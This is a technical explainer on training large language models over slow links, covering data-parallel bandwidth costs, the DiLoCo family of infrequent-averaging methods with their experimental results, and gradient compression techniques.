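# Training Large AI Models over Slow Links: Methods, Record of Runs, and Forecasts of Scale

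## Why training needs fast links, and what a slow link costs

Companies that build large AI models train them on thousands of specialised chips at once. The chips are nearly always in one data centre, because they must exchange results every few seconds and only short, very fast cables carry that traffic easily. A distributed run is a training run whose machines communicate over far slower links, such as long-distance fibre or ordinary internet connections. How large such a run can get depends first on how much data the machines must exchange, which follows from how training works.

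### One training step

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which determine how it turns text into a prediction of what comes next. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training begins with random parameters and improves them over many small steps, each using one batch of tokens from the training data.

The AI company Hugging Face, in *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, divides a step into three parts. In the forward pass the model runs over the batch and predicts each next token, and a formula, the loss, scores how wrong the predictions are. The backward pass then works back through the model to compute the gradient: for every parameter, one number that gives the change in the loss if that parameter rose slightly. Finally an update rule, the optimiser, moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest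 form:

new parameter = old parameter − (learning rate × gradient)

The learning rate is a small constant. The optimisers in common use are more elaborate, but they need the same gradient.

The gradient contains one number per parameter, so training a model with 671 billion parameters produces 671 billion gradient numbers at every step, regardless of batch size.

### Data parallelism

The simplest way to put many machines on one job is to divide the data. Each worker, meaning a machine or a whole cluster that acts as one unit, holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. With K workers and equal shares, the average of their gradients

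g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

is the gradient that a single machine would have computed from the entire batch. Every worker applies this same average, so the copies stay identical and the next step can begin. Without the exchange, each copy would fit its own share of the data and the copies would drift apart.

*How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, works out the traffic. The forward pass needs none. During the backward pass the workers run an operation with the name all-reduce: they first pass slices of the gradient around until each slice has been summed somewhere, then pass the finished sums around until everyone has all of them. Each worker therefore sends about twice the size of the gradient. That amount depends on the model and not on the batch, while computing time does grow with the batch, so a link keeps up only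 if

tokens per chip per step > C / W

where C is the chip's speed in operations per second and W the link's speed in bytes per second, for gradients of 16-bit numbers. Google's TPU v5p chip, on the links inside its own cluster, needs about 2,550 tokens per step, which is easy to arrange. With a home upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mb/s) in the same formula, the answer is about 61 million tokens.

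Developers cannot simply feed each chip that much. A bigger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but past a certain size, called the critical batch size, the extra accuracy helps very little. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a maximum batch of 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens, or 63 million tokens in total, spread over 2,048 chips. One chip on a home connection would need almost all 63 million tokens.

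Other forms of parallelism divide the model itself, and some of them require much more frequent communication. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications between chips, which must synchronise after every one or two multiplications, as the research organisation Epoch AI explains in *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. Data parallelism needs one exchange per step, so it is the natural starting point when the machines are far apart.

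### Counting the compute

The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations). With a small s, FLOP/s is a rate: operations per second. A rule of thumb gives the total from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, another chapter of the same textbook, derives the factor of 6. For each token, the forward pass uses two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass uses four more, two to compute the parameter's gradient and two to carry the error back to earlier layers. The rule leaves out part of the work of attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, but this is less than a tenth of the total for sequences of a few thousand tokens in a large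 model.

For mixture-of-experts models, N in the rule counts only the parameters active for each token, because these models contain many alternative blocks, or experts, and send each token through only a few. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

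With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a larger model on less data or a smaller model on more. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best balance and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this prediction by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but on four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. This work led to the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Critics later questioned the fits behind the rule, but Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the ratio stays near 20 under all three possible interpretations of the original paper's parameter counts, which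 differ by up to 15.2%.

With D = 20N, the 6ND rule gives a training compute of 120N². A model ten times larger therefore takes a hundred times the compute, but its gradient is only ten times longer. If a method cuts traffic by a factor of ten, the same connection can support a model ten times larger, and so a run with a hundred times the compute, provided enough chips are available.

Many developers train small models on far more data than Chinchilla scaling recommends because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter. Compute still grows with the square of model size as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters, whatever its value, stays the same from one model to the next. If developers change the ratio as they scale up, estimates of compute based on this rule will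 be wrong.

### How fast the links are

Network speeds are measured in bits per second, and eight bits make a byte. For links inside a rack, NVIDIA lists 3.6 terabytes per second for each Rubin chip, counting both directions, which is double the previous generation's speed. Between racks, 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) per chip is common, and DeepSeek's cluster had the same speed.

Bandwidth between data centres varies widely. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions on links of 2–5 Gb/s, using a method that exchanges updates only occasionally. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts the total capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA at 200 Tb/s and takes 10 Gb/s as typical of a business internet connection.

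| Link | Speed | Multiple of a home upload |
|---|---|---|
| Between chips in one rack (NVIDIA Rubin) | 28,800 Gb/s per chip | 480,000 |
| Between racks in one data centre | 400 Gb/s per chip | 6,700 |
| Between data centres: an entire undersea cable (MAREA) | 200,000 Gb/s | 3,300,000 |
| Between data centres: Google's four-region run | 2–5 Gb/s | 33–83 |
| Business internet connection | 10 Gb/s | 170 |
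| Home connection, upload | 0.06 Gb/s | 1 |

The home figure comes from Epoch AI and fits the United States better than the rest of the world. According to the IEEE Communications Society's technology blog, the speed-test company Ookla measured a median US upload speed of 68 Mb/s in early 2026. SpeedOf.Me's *State of Internet Speed H1 2026* gives 39 Mb/s for desktop machines across its whole index.

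The speed gap between local and wide-area links also seems wider than the literature sometimes suggests. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, a survey by Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), puts wide-area links at 10 to 100 times slower than the links between neighbouring chips. With current NVIDIA hardware, a 10 Gb/s connection is nearly 3,000 times slower than those links.

Distance also adds delay. A signal in fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, and Dong and colleagues put the delay between the United States and Australia at up to 200 milliseconds. That would make tensor parallelism impractical, but it has little effect on data parallelism over a home connection, where sending the gradient takes much longer.

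### Two sums for a home connection

How much longer is the subject of two short calculations in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The first takes a model like DeepSeek-V3 and asks how long training would last with plain data parallelism, 32-bit gradients and 60 Mb/s:

- Number of updates: 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per batch ≈ 235,000.
- Data per update: 2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ≈ 43 trillion bits.
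- Time per update: 43 trillion bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days.
- Time for the run: 235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years.

By comparison, DeepSeek reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens on its 2,048 chips. At that rate, training on all 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 54 days, or about 20 seconds per update.

The factor of 2 in the second line stands for one upload and one download at equal speed. It is still about right for home connections, where downloads are usually several times faster than uploads, because each worker in a standard all-reduce uploads about twice the size of the gradient. The count of updates is a few per cent too low, since DeepSeek used smaller batches for the first 469 billion tokens.

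More workers would not help, because each would still have to send and receive a gradient for the full model, and the number of updates would stay the same unless the batch grew. The mixture-of-experts design increases traffic relative to compute, because compute scales with the 37 billion active parameters while traffic scales with all 671 billion. By the 6ND rule, a dense model with 37 billion parameters trained on the same data would need the same compute, but sending its gradients would take a little under 300 years.

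The second calculation does the reverse, finding how large the model can be if the workers spend at most ten minutes on each synchronisation.

- Data in ten minutes: 60 million bits per second × 600 seconds = 36 billion bits.
- Half for the upload and half for the download: 18 billion bits.
- At 32 bits per parameter: about 560 million parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 600 million.

Training a compute-optimal model of 600 million parameters takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/76,000 of what DeepSeek-V3 took. Ten-minute pauses would also add too much time to a long run, since 235,000 of them add up to four and a half years.

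Both sums assume the crudest method. An engineer can improve on it by making the exchanges less frequent, sending fewer bits per parameter, sending data while the chips keep computing, or not giving every worker the whole model. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told the AI newsletter Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training runs. But Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research, three companies that organise training over the internet, have trained models with billions of parameters this way, and Epoch AI was optimistic in a later article that bandwidth would not stop them from going much further.

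### Two kinds of distributed run

In a multi-site run, one operator controls all the data centres and connects them with private or leased fibre, so it can buy more capacity if the links are too slow. An internet run uses the public internet, usually with machines that belong to many owners, and has to work with the connections available. Dong and colleagues make a similar distinction between "organizational" and "community-driven" training. Presenters at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, tentatively attributed multi-site runs to limits on electrical power, and community runs mainly to an ideology of open source and preventing the concentration of power.

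Bandwidth is a problem for both kinds, though on very different scales. Douillard reports that, in a simulation, ordinary data parallelism across eight data centres needed 198 Gb/s. That is more than a business connection provides, but dedicated fibre can supply it.

Unreliable and unequal machines are a second difficulty. In plain data parallelism, every worker waits for the slowest one, and a worker that drops out can stall the step. This is a problem at large scale even when all the machines have a single owner. In Douillard's simulations with high rates of hardware failure, data parallelism achieved only 27% "goodput", or useful training. Volunteers' machines also differ in speed, memory and manufacturer, and they drop out when their owners want them back.

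Trust is also a problem, mainly for runs over the internet. Every participant updates their copy of the model with the average gradient, so one who sends false numbers, whether by accident, out of malice or to collect a reward for work not done, can damage the whole run. Epoch AI believes that neither unreliable machines nor trust will ultimately prevent training at scale. It points to systems that already cope with unreliable machines, but offers no comparable evidence on trust.

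The scale of these runs is worth forecasting because developers' and governments' plans depend on it. Developers want clusters that draw several gigawatts, but utilities struggle to deliver that much power in one place. In the United States, connection requests above 200 megawatts take more than 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper by governance researchers, expects power constraints to push more developers to train across several sites. Smaller groups hope to pool computing power that none of them could afford alone. Many proposed rules for AI, including those that apply above a threshold of training compute, assume that large runs happen in a few visible places. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centres capable of frontier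 training, even across multiple locations, so governments would have few companies to monitor. A run of the same size over the internet could use computers belonging to thousands of owners.

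## Averaging copies of the model at intervals

In plain data parallelism, workers exchange data at every training step. The most direct way to cut that traffic is to let each worker train its own copy of the model for many steps and average the copies only occasionally. The copies drift apart between averages, so the method works only if their average is still a good model.

### Local SGD and federated averaging

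The idea is older than large language models. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 1993 paper by Olvi Mangasarian and Mikhail Solodov and lists several later reinventions. The method is often called local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the simplest optimiser.

Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced another version, federated averaging, in 2017 to train models on mobile phones without collecting the owners' private data. A server sends the current model to the phones, each phone takes several steps on its own data, and the server averages the resulting models. If each phone takes only one step on a batch of the same size, the method is ordinary data parallelism.

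*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 image-recognition study which concluded that local SGD has problems at scale, for instance with 16 or more workers. Most earlier work synchronised at least every 20 steps, which is too often for a slow link. Meanwhile, researchers in federated learning had begun to replace the server's plain average with a second optimiser. DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, combines that second optimiser with much longer intervals between synchronisations, and most later work in this area builds on it.

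### The DiLoCo algorithm

Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every worker starts from the same shared model, θ.
2. Each worker k takes H inner steps on its own share of the data, without communicating. The inner optimiser is AdamW, the most widely used one for language models, which sets the size of each parameter's step from running averages of its past gradients.
3. Each worker subtracts its new model θₖ from the model it started with. The difference, Δₖ = θ − θₖ, is the pseudo-gradient. It has one number per parameter, like a gradient, but it covers H steps of progress.
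4. The workers average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K) / K.
5. An outer step updates the shared model, using a rule with the name Nesterov momentum:

u ← μu + ηΔ

θ ← θ − μu − ηΔ

Here u is a running total of past pseudo-gradients, starting at zero. The momentum μ determines how much of that total carries over to the next round, and η is the outer learning rate. Douillard and colleagues settled on μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7. After each update, all workers copy the new θ and begin the next round.

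Two older methods are special cases of this one. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the new model is the average of the workers' models, as in federated averaging. If H is also 1 and the inner steps are simple gradient steps, the result is data parallelism.

AdamW's running averages stay on each worker. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronising them too, which tripled the traffic without a significant gain.

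Each exchange is as large as in data parallelism, but happens only once every H steps. With H = 500, a model like DeepSeek-V3 would need about 10 years over home connections instead of 5,000. That is still far too long, so internet runs usually combine this method with compression.

### An example with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ. Worker A's data favour the value 2 and worker B's data favour 4, so the best value overall is 3. Each worker's gradient is θ minus its favoured value, which is θ − 2 for A and θ − 4 for B. Both workers start at θ = 10 and take H = 2 inner steps with a learning rate of 0.1. The inner steps here use simple gradient descent instead of AdamW to keep the arithmetic short.

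- Worker A: 10 − 0.1 × 8 = 9.2, then 9.2 − 0.1 × 7.2 = 8.48. Its pseudo-gradient is 10 − 8.48 = 1.52.
- Worker B: 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 9.4, then 9.4 − 0.1 × 5.4 = 8.86. Its pseudo-gradient is 10 − 8.86 = 1.14.
- Mean pseudo-gradient: (1.52 + 1.14) / 2 = 1.33.
- Plain averaging: θ = 10 − 1.33 = 8.67.
- DiLoCo: u = 0.7 × 1.33 = 0.931, so θ = 10 − 0.9 × 0.931 − 0.931 = 8.23.

The difference is small after one round, but it grows as u accumulates:

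| After round | Plain averaging | Outer step with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.67 | 8.23 |
| 2 | 7.59 | 6.16 |
| 3 | 6.72 | 4.12 |
| 4 | 6.01 | 2.38 |

Plain averaging needs nine rounds to get as close to 3 as DiLoCo does in three. In the fourth round, momentum carries the parameter past 3, and with these settings it would swing back and forth before settling. In real runs the inner learning rate falls during training, so the pseudo-gradients shrink too.

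### Why momentum helps

If the workers push a parameter by Δ in the same direction every round, the total u builds up until each outer step moves the parameter by ηΔ / (1 − μ), which is 7Δ with the settings above. If the push changes direction every round, most of the contributions to u cancel, and each step moves the parameter by only about Δ. Momentum therefore amplifies pushes that are consistent across rounds, relative to noise that changes from one round to the next.

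This is more useful with many workers. When workers' pseudo-gradients point in different directions, they partly cancel, so their average is shorter than the individual ones. Douillard and colleagues found that when each worker trained on a different kind of text, the length of the average was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of workers.

They also tried other outer optimisers. Simple gradient steps and Adam, a close relative of AdamW, both did poorly, and Adam was unstable. More recently, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of momentum on a 178-million-parameter model in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* Momentum lowered the final loss from 2.990 to 2.950 with 8 workers, and from 3.601 to 3.355 with 128 workers. They tuned the outer learning rate both with and without momentum, so larger steps alone do not account for the gain.

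The theory is less settled than the practice. Charles and colleagues point out that a pseudo-gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, so the usual justification for using a momentum optimiser does not strictly apply.

### The first experiment and its replication

Douillard and colleagues trained models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters on C4, a dataset of web text. In the main experiment, they first trained a 150-million-parameter model normally for 24,000 steps. Eight workers then trained it with DiLoCo for 64,000 steps each, synchronising every 500 steps, or 128 times in all.

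The experiments measured model quality by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

| Method | Compute | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1x | 1x | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, 8x batch | 8x | 1x | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 workers, H = 500 | 8x | 1x | 15.02 |
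| One worker, 8x as many steps | 8x | 8x | 14.72 |

With the same compute, DiLoCo reached a loss about 0.018 lower than data parallelism while communicating 500 times less often. But the data-parallel run was a weak baseline. It used a batch of 4.2 million tokens, which is very large for a model of this size, and the last row suggests that much of its compute was wasted. Training with smaller batches on the same compute gave a lower loss than either run, though it took eight times as long.

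Lengthening the interval from H = 50 to H = 1,000 cut the number of exchanges by a factor of 20 and raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Adding workers beyond eight helped little. When the workers' data differed, perplexity was 15.02 with 8 workers, 14.91 with 16 and 14.96 with 64, even though 64 workers used eight times the compute of 8. The advantage of eight workers over one seemed to grow with model size, from 4.3% at 60 million parameters to about 7.5% at 150 and 400 million.

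The company Prime Intellect repeated the main experiment with open code in *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024), training a 150-million-parameter model from scratch, again with 8 workers and H = 500. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 13.73, against 13.68 for data parallelism with the same compute. This supports the claim that DiLoCo can match data parallelism with an oversized batch, but not the claim that it does better.

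The replication also found two problems, the first of which is slow early progress. DiLoCo with 8 workers caught up with data parallelism only at the end of 88,000 steps, and it was significantly worse at 44,000 steps. For a run that short, Jaghouar and colleagues recommend four workers.

The second problem appeared at 1.1 billion parameters, with four workers and 44,000 steps:

| Method | Perplexity |
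|---|---|
| One worker, a quarter of the compute | 11.85 |
| Data parallelism | 10.52 |
| DiLoCo, H = 125 | 10.76 |
| DiLoCo, H = 500 | 11.14 |

Quadrupling the compute with data parallelism lowered the loss. DiLoCo achieved slightly more than half of that reduction with H = 500 and about four-fifths of it with H = 125. Jaghouar and colleagues suspect that too few synchronisations caused the shortfall, because the larger batch meant that workers synchronised only a quarter as often per token. If so, values of H from different studies are hard to compare without knowing the batch sizes.

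The method worked on real connections. Four machines with eight GPUs each, in Canada, Finland and two US states, trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model over links of 127 to 935 Mb/s. The machines computed for about 67.5 minutes, then exchanged updates for 5 minutes, so communication took 6.9% of the time. Some faster machines also had to wait for slower ones.

### How quality changes with model size

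Earlier tests used a single batch size and a handful of small models, so they could not settle how DiLoCo compares with data parallelism. Charles and colleagues at Google did a much more thorough study. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with data parallelism and with DiLoCo on 1, 2, 4 and 8 workers. They used 20 tokens per parameter and set H to 30. For each combination they searched for the best learning rates and batch size, so an oversized batch no longer handicapped the data-parallel runs.

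They then fitted formulas to the best settings, and used the predictions to train models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. Some of the final losses were:

| Parameters | Data parallelism | DiLoCo, 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 180 million | 2.950 | 2.943 | 2.957 | 2.981 | 3.019 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
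| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | 2.451 | 2.464 | 2.472 | 2.493 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | – |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | – |

Whether DiLoCo wins depends on the number of workers:

- With one worker, DiLoCo has a lower loss at every size. It saves no communication, though, because there is only one copy of the model, and all the chips training it still exchange gradients at every step. The gain comes entirely from the occasional momentum step.
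- With two workers, DiLoCo loses up to 1.3 billion parameters and wins from 2.4 billion upwards.
- With four workers, it loses at every size, by 0.006 at 2.4 billion parameters and above.
- With eight workers, it loses at every size up to 2.4 billion, the largest that Charles and colleagues tried.

The paper's summary is more favourable, stating that DiLoCo "scales better than data-parallel training with model size". This holds for the seven sizes with fully tuned settings, where the gap shrinks steadily as models grow. The evidence is weaker for larger models. The four-worker gap is the same at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters, and results at the two largest sizes depend on the method used to predict the settings. With a second method, one-worker DiLoCo reached 2.103 at 10 billion parameters, worse than data parallelism. The two methods' results differed by 0.017, more than any gap between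 DiLoCo and data parallelism at that size.

Charles and colleagues also fitted a power law to the losses for each method, with N as the number of parameters:

| Method | Fitted loss |
|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 18.129 × N^−0.0953 |
| DiLoCo, 1 worker | 18.363 × N^−0.0961 |
| DiLoCo, 2 workers | 18.768 × N^−0.0969 |
| DiLoCo, 4 workers | 19.762 × N^−0.0992 |
| DiLoCo, 8 workers | 21.051 × N^−0.1018 |

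The exponents are steeper with more workers, so each DiLoCo curve eventually crosses the one for data parallelism. Setting the formulas equal puts the crossing at roughly 2.5 billion parameters for two workers, 4 billion for four and 10 billion for eight. The experiments match the prediction for two workers but not for four, which were still behind at 10 billion. At that size, the formulas for data parallelism and four workers give losses of about 2.02 and 2.01, while the actual losses were 2.090 and 2.096. An error of 0.07 or more is harmless for many purposes, but it is too large to predict which of two nearly equal methods will have the lower loss, so the crossing point for eight workers is unreliable.

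The findings about settings are more robust. The best outer learning rate hardly changes with model size, at least from 335 million parameters upwards, so a developer can tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. It does rise with the number of workers and with H.

The best batch size grows with both model size and the number of workers. According to the fitted formulas, the best batch for a 2.4-billion-parameter model is about 1.7 times as large under DiLoCo with one worker as under data parallelism, and about 3.5 times as large with eight workers. When the batch is too big, results worsen quickly under data parallelism but much less quickly under DiLoCo. A developer who has many chips and wants to finish soon must use large batches, and even DiLoCo with eight workers can then outperform data parallelism.

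Longer intervals between averaging steps raised the loss, but less for larger models. Training on 4 or 16 times as many tokens barely changed how the methods compared, so the comparison should also hold for models trained well past the Chinchilla ratio.

Charles and colleagues simulated how fast the links between sites need to be for a training run to spend at least half its time computing. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, data parallelism needs 324 Gb/s, whereas DiLoCo with H = 300 needs 1.7 Gb/s, which a business connection can supply but a home connection cannot.

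### The price of more workers

A gap of 0.03 in loss is easier to judge as the extra compute that a run with eight workers would need to match the loss of a run with one. Epoch AI interprets this study as showing that going from 1 to 8 workers raises loss about as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5.

Charles and colleagues supply what is needed to check this, in a formula that covers all of the DiLoCo runs together:

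loss ≈ 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × K^0.0116

- Going from K = 1 to K = 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.0116 ≈ 1.024.
- To make up for this, the model must be larger by a factor of 1.024^(1/0.0985) ≈ 1.28.
- At 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so it must rise by 1.28² ≈ 1.6x.

The formula assumes that the penalty is the same for all model sizes, but in the measured losses it falls as models grow. Applying the same conversion to individual rows of the loss table gives 2.2x at 35 million parameters, 1.7x at 180 million, 1.5x at 550 million, 1.4x at 1.3 billion and 1.3x at 2.4 billion. Epoch AI's figure is therefore a fair middle value, though slightly pessimistic for the largest models. If the baseline is data parallelism instead of one-worker DiLoCo, the penalty for eight workers is about 1.25x at 2.4 billion parameters.

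The experiments by Horoi and colleagues are a good independent check because they used different data and a different code base, but the same H and 20 tokens per parameter. With the exponent from Charles and colleagues, their losses imply a penalty for eight workers of about 1.8x at 178 million parameters and 1.4x at 512 million, close to the values above.

Horoi and colleagues also tested well beyond eight workers, where the penalty grew much faster than the formula predicts. At 178 million parameters, the measured losses imply a penalty of about 24x for 128 workers, compared with 3.1x by the formula. At 512 million parameters, the penalty for 64 workers was about 5.6x, compared with 2.7x by the formula. Some of this is probably avoidable, because Charles and colleagues found that more workers call for a larger batch. Horoi and colleagues kept the total batch fixed, so each of the 128 workers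 processed only about 4,000 tokens per step. Still, each doubling of workers raised the loss by more than the previous one. A power law fitted to 1–8 workers misses that pattern, which makes any extrapolation to thousands of workers less reliable.

These estimates are all for H = 30, but a run over home connections would need to synchronise far less often, which would increase the penalty. In experiments by Horoi and colleagues at 178 million parameters, raising H from 30 to 240 increased the eight-worker penalty from 1.8x to about 2.6x. Charles and colleagues found trends that suggest a smaller effect in larger models, but they did not publish a fitted law for H.

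Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MuLoCo*, trained a larger model, with 15 billion parameters, using 16 DiLoCo workers and H = 30. Its loss was 1.906, 1% above the 1.887 reached with data parallelism. One-worker DiLoCo reached 1.891, so it did not beat data parallelism here either. They predicted the settings from smaller models and did not tune them at this size, so small differences may not mean much. Converting the 1% gap into compute is also risky, because loss falls more slowly as it approaches the lowest level any model can reach, so the same gap represents more compute there.

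### Changing the optimiser or the average

If disagreement between workers causes the penalty, changing the steps each worker takes or the way their results are combined could reduce it.

*MuLoCo* takes the first route and replaces AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser. Most of a language model's parameters belong to large matrices. Each update to a matrix combines separate directions of different strengths, and Muon makes these strengths nearly equal. Thérien and colleagues found that the pseudo-gradients of Muon workers stay closer to what a single worker would have produced, and that averaging destroys less of them. They add that this does not prove a causal link.

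MuLoCo had a lower loss than DiLoCo in every comparison, across 1 to 16 workers and models from 150 million to 3.1 billion parameters. At 416 million parameters with eight workers, for example, it reached 2.648 against DiLoCo's 2.724. Part of this gain comes from the optimiser, since Muon also beats AdamW in data parallelism. A better test compares each method with data parallelism using the same optimiser, and MuLoCo still did better there with more than two workers. It also tolerated batches two to four times larger at 3.1 billion parameters, and Muon added less than 1% to the time per step.

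At 15 billion parameters and with 16 workers, MuLoCo's loss was 1.917, slightly worse than DiLoCo's 1.906 and 2.8% above that of data parallelism with Muon. MuLoCo's average score on seven benchmarks was marginally higher than DiLoCo's, 65.9% against 65.7%, and it used a larger batch. Better tuning might restore its lead, which is so far well established only up to about 3 billion parameters.

Horoi and colleagues noticed that DiLoCo's outer step resembles model merging, in which developers combine several specialised versions of a model into one. Researchers in that field have long dealt with updates that interfere with one another, so Horoi and colleagues tried five of their techniques in place of the plain average. Two techniques that discard part of each update did no better than averaging, and a third was much worse. The best technique averages the updates, then sets every direction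 in each matrix to the same strength, the mean of the original strengths. Horoi and colleagues added Nesterov momentum to this technique and named the result IsoLoCo.

| Model | Workers | H | DiLoCo | IsoLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 million | 8 | 30 | 2.950 | 2.889 |
| 178 million | 8 | 240 | 3.008 | 2.991 |
| 178 million | 128 | 30 | 3.355 | 3.160 |
| 512 million | 64 | 30 | 2.863 | 2.716 |
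| 1 billion | 8 | 30 | 2.450 | 2.421 |

IsoLoCo's gain is largest with many workers, where DiLoCo trails data parallelism the most. At 178 million parameters and 128 workers, IsoLoCo reduced the gap to data parallelism from 16.5% to 9.7%. Most of the improvement comes from weakening the few strongest directions, which otherwise dominate the update. Muon and IsoLoCo do similar things at different stages, so their gains overlap, but combining them worked best with 32 or more workers.

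The second row is the most important for slow links. When the workers synchronised every 240 steps, the gain fell from 2.1% to 0.6%. Horoi and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that IsoLoCo is compatible with long intervals, but most of the benefit is gone. They tested no models above 1 billion parameters and expect smaller relative gains in larger ones.

All of these methods use a fixed interval and a single average over all workers, but neither is strictly necessary. Workers could synchronise often while the model is changing quickly and less often later. Jaghouar and colleagues kept H constant in their runs, but the slow start they observed with eight workers is a reason to try an adaptive interval.

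In gossip averaging, each worker averages its model with one or a few neighbours instead of with the whole network, so no worker has to wait for the slowest machine in the network. Information spreads over several rounds. Suppose four workers hold the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 for some parameter. If the first two average with each other and the last two do the same, the values become 2, 2, 6 and 6. If each worker then averages with one from the other pair, all four reach the overall mean of 4. In a large network the copies only approach the mean, because every worker also keeps training between exchanges.

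The drawback is that workers begin each round from slightly different models, so their pseudo-gradients no longer share a starting point. An experiment by Douillard and colleagues suggests that training can tolerate large differences of this kind. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on eight workers, each with different data. Each worker had a 50% chance of missing each synchronisation, and a worker that missed one carried on from its own copy. Final perplexity rose by only 2.1%.

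## Sending smaller updates

Workers can compress their updates to a small fraction of their full size, either instead of averaging less often or in addition to it. Averaging less often doesn't make each exchange smaller, and for a model like DeepSeek-V3, each uncompressed upload takes about four days on a home connection.

### Three ways to shrink an update

*SCAPE* (2026), a recent paper on sparse communication, divides compression methods into quantisation, sparsification and low-rank approximation.

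Quantisation means sending each number with fewer bits, so it can shrink an update by at most a factor of 32, from 32 bits per number to one. In *QSGD*, Alistarh, Grubic and colleagues (2016) rounded each number up or down at random, with odds that make the average equal the original number. If the levels are 0 and 1, for example, 0.3 becomes 1 30% of the time and 0 otherwise. They proved that about 2.8 bits per number are enough if training may take up to twice as many steps, and tested the method on image and speech models.

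Sparsification means sending only some of the numbers in an update, usually the largest in absolute value (top-k). The sender must also transmit their positions, which can take more bits than the values. If the numbers are instead chosen at random, workers with the same random seed can reconstruct the positions themselves, but large values are as likely to be dropped as small ones. *Deep Gradient Compression* (Lin, 2017) found that 99.9% of the gradient exchange was redundant in small image, speech and language models, and cut traffic by a factor of 270 to 600 without losing accuracy.

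Low-rank approximation works on one parameter matrix at a time. If an update M with n rows and m columns changes the matrix mainly in a few directions, the product of two thin matrices comes close to it:

M ≈ PQᵀ

To send an n × m matrix, the workers can send two factors, P with n rows and Q with m rows, each with r columns, where r is the rank. This takes r × (n + m) numbers instead of n × m. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 32, that is 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 64 times fewer. *PowerSGD* (Vogels, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2019) found the two factors with little computation by starting from the previous step's Q. At rank 4, a small language model trained this way matched the perplexity of uncompressed training with 120 times less traffic.

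### Error feedback

Random rounding is right on average, but top-k selection is not, because it drops the small values every time. Suppose a worker computes the same update, (1.0, 0.6, −0.4, 0.2), in two successive rounds and may send only one of the four numbers. Without a correction, it sends the 1.0 both times and the other three parameters never change. With error feedback, it stores whatever it did not send and adds this remainder to the next update:

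| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New update | (1.0, 0.6, −0.4, 0.2) | (1.0, 0.6, −0.4, 0.2) |
| Update plus stored remainder | (1.0, 0.6, −0.4, 0.2) | (1.0, 1.2, −0.8, 0.4) |
| Message | (1.0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1.2, 0, 0) |
| New remainder | (0, 0.6, −0.4, 0.2) | (1.0, 0, −0.8, 0.4) |

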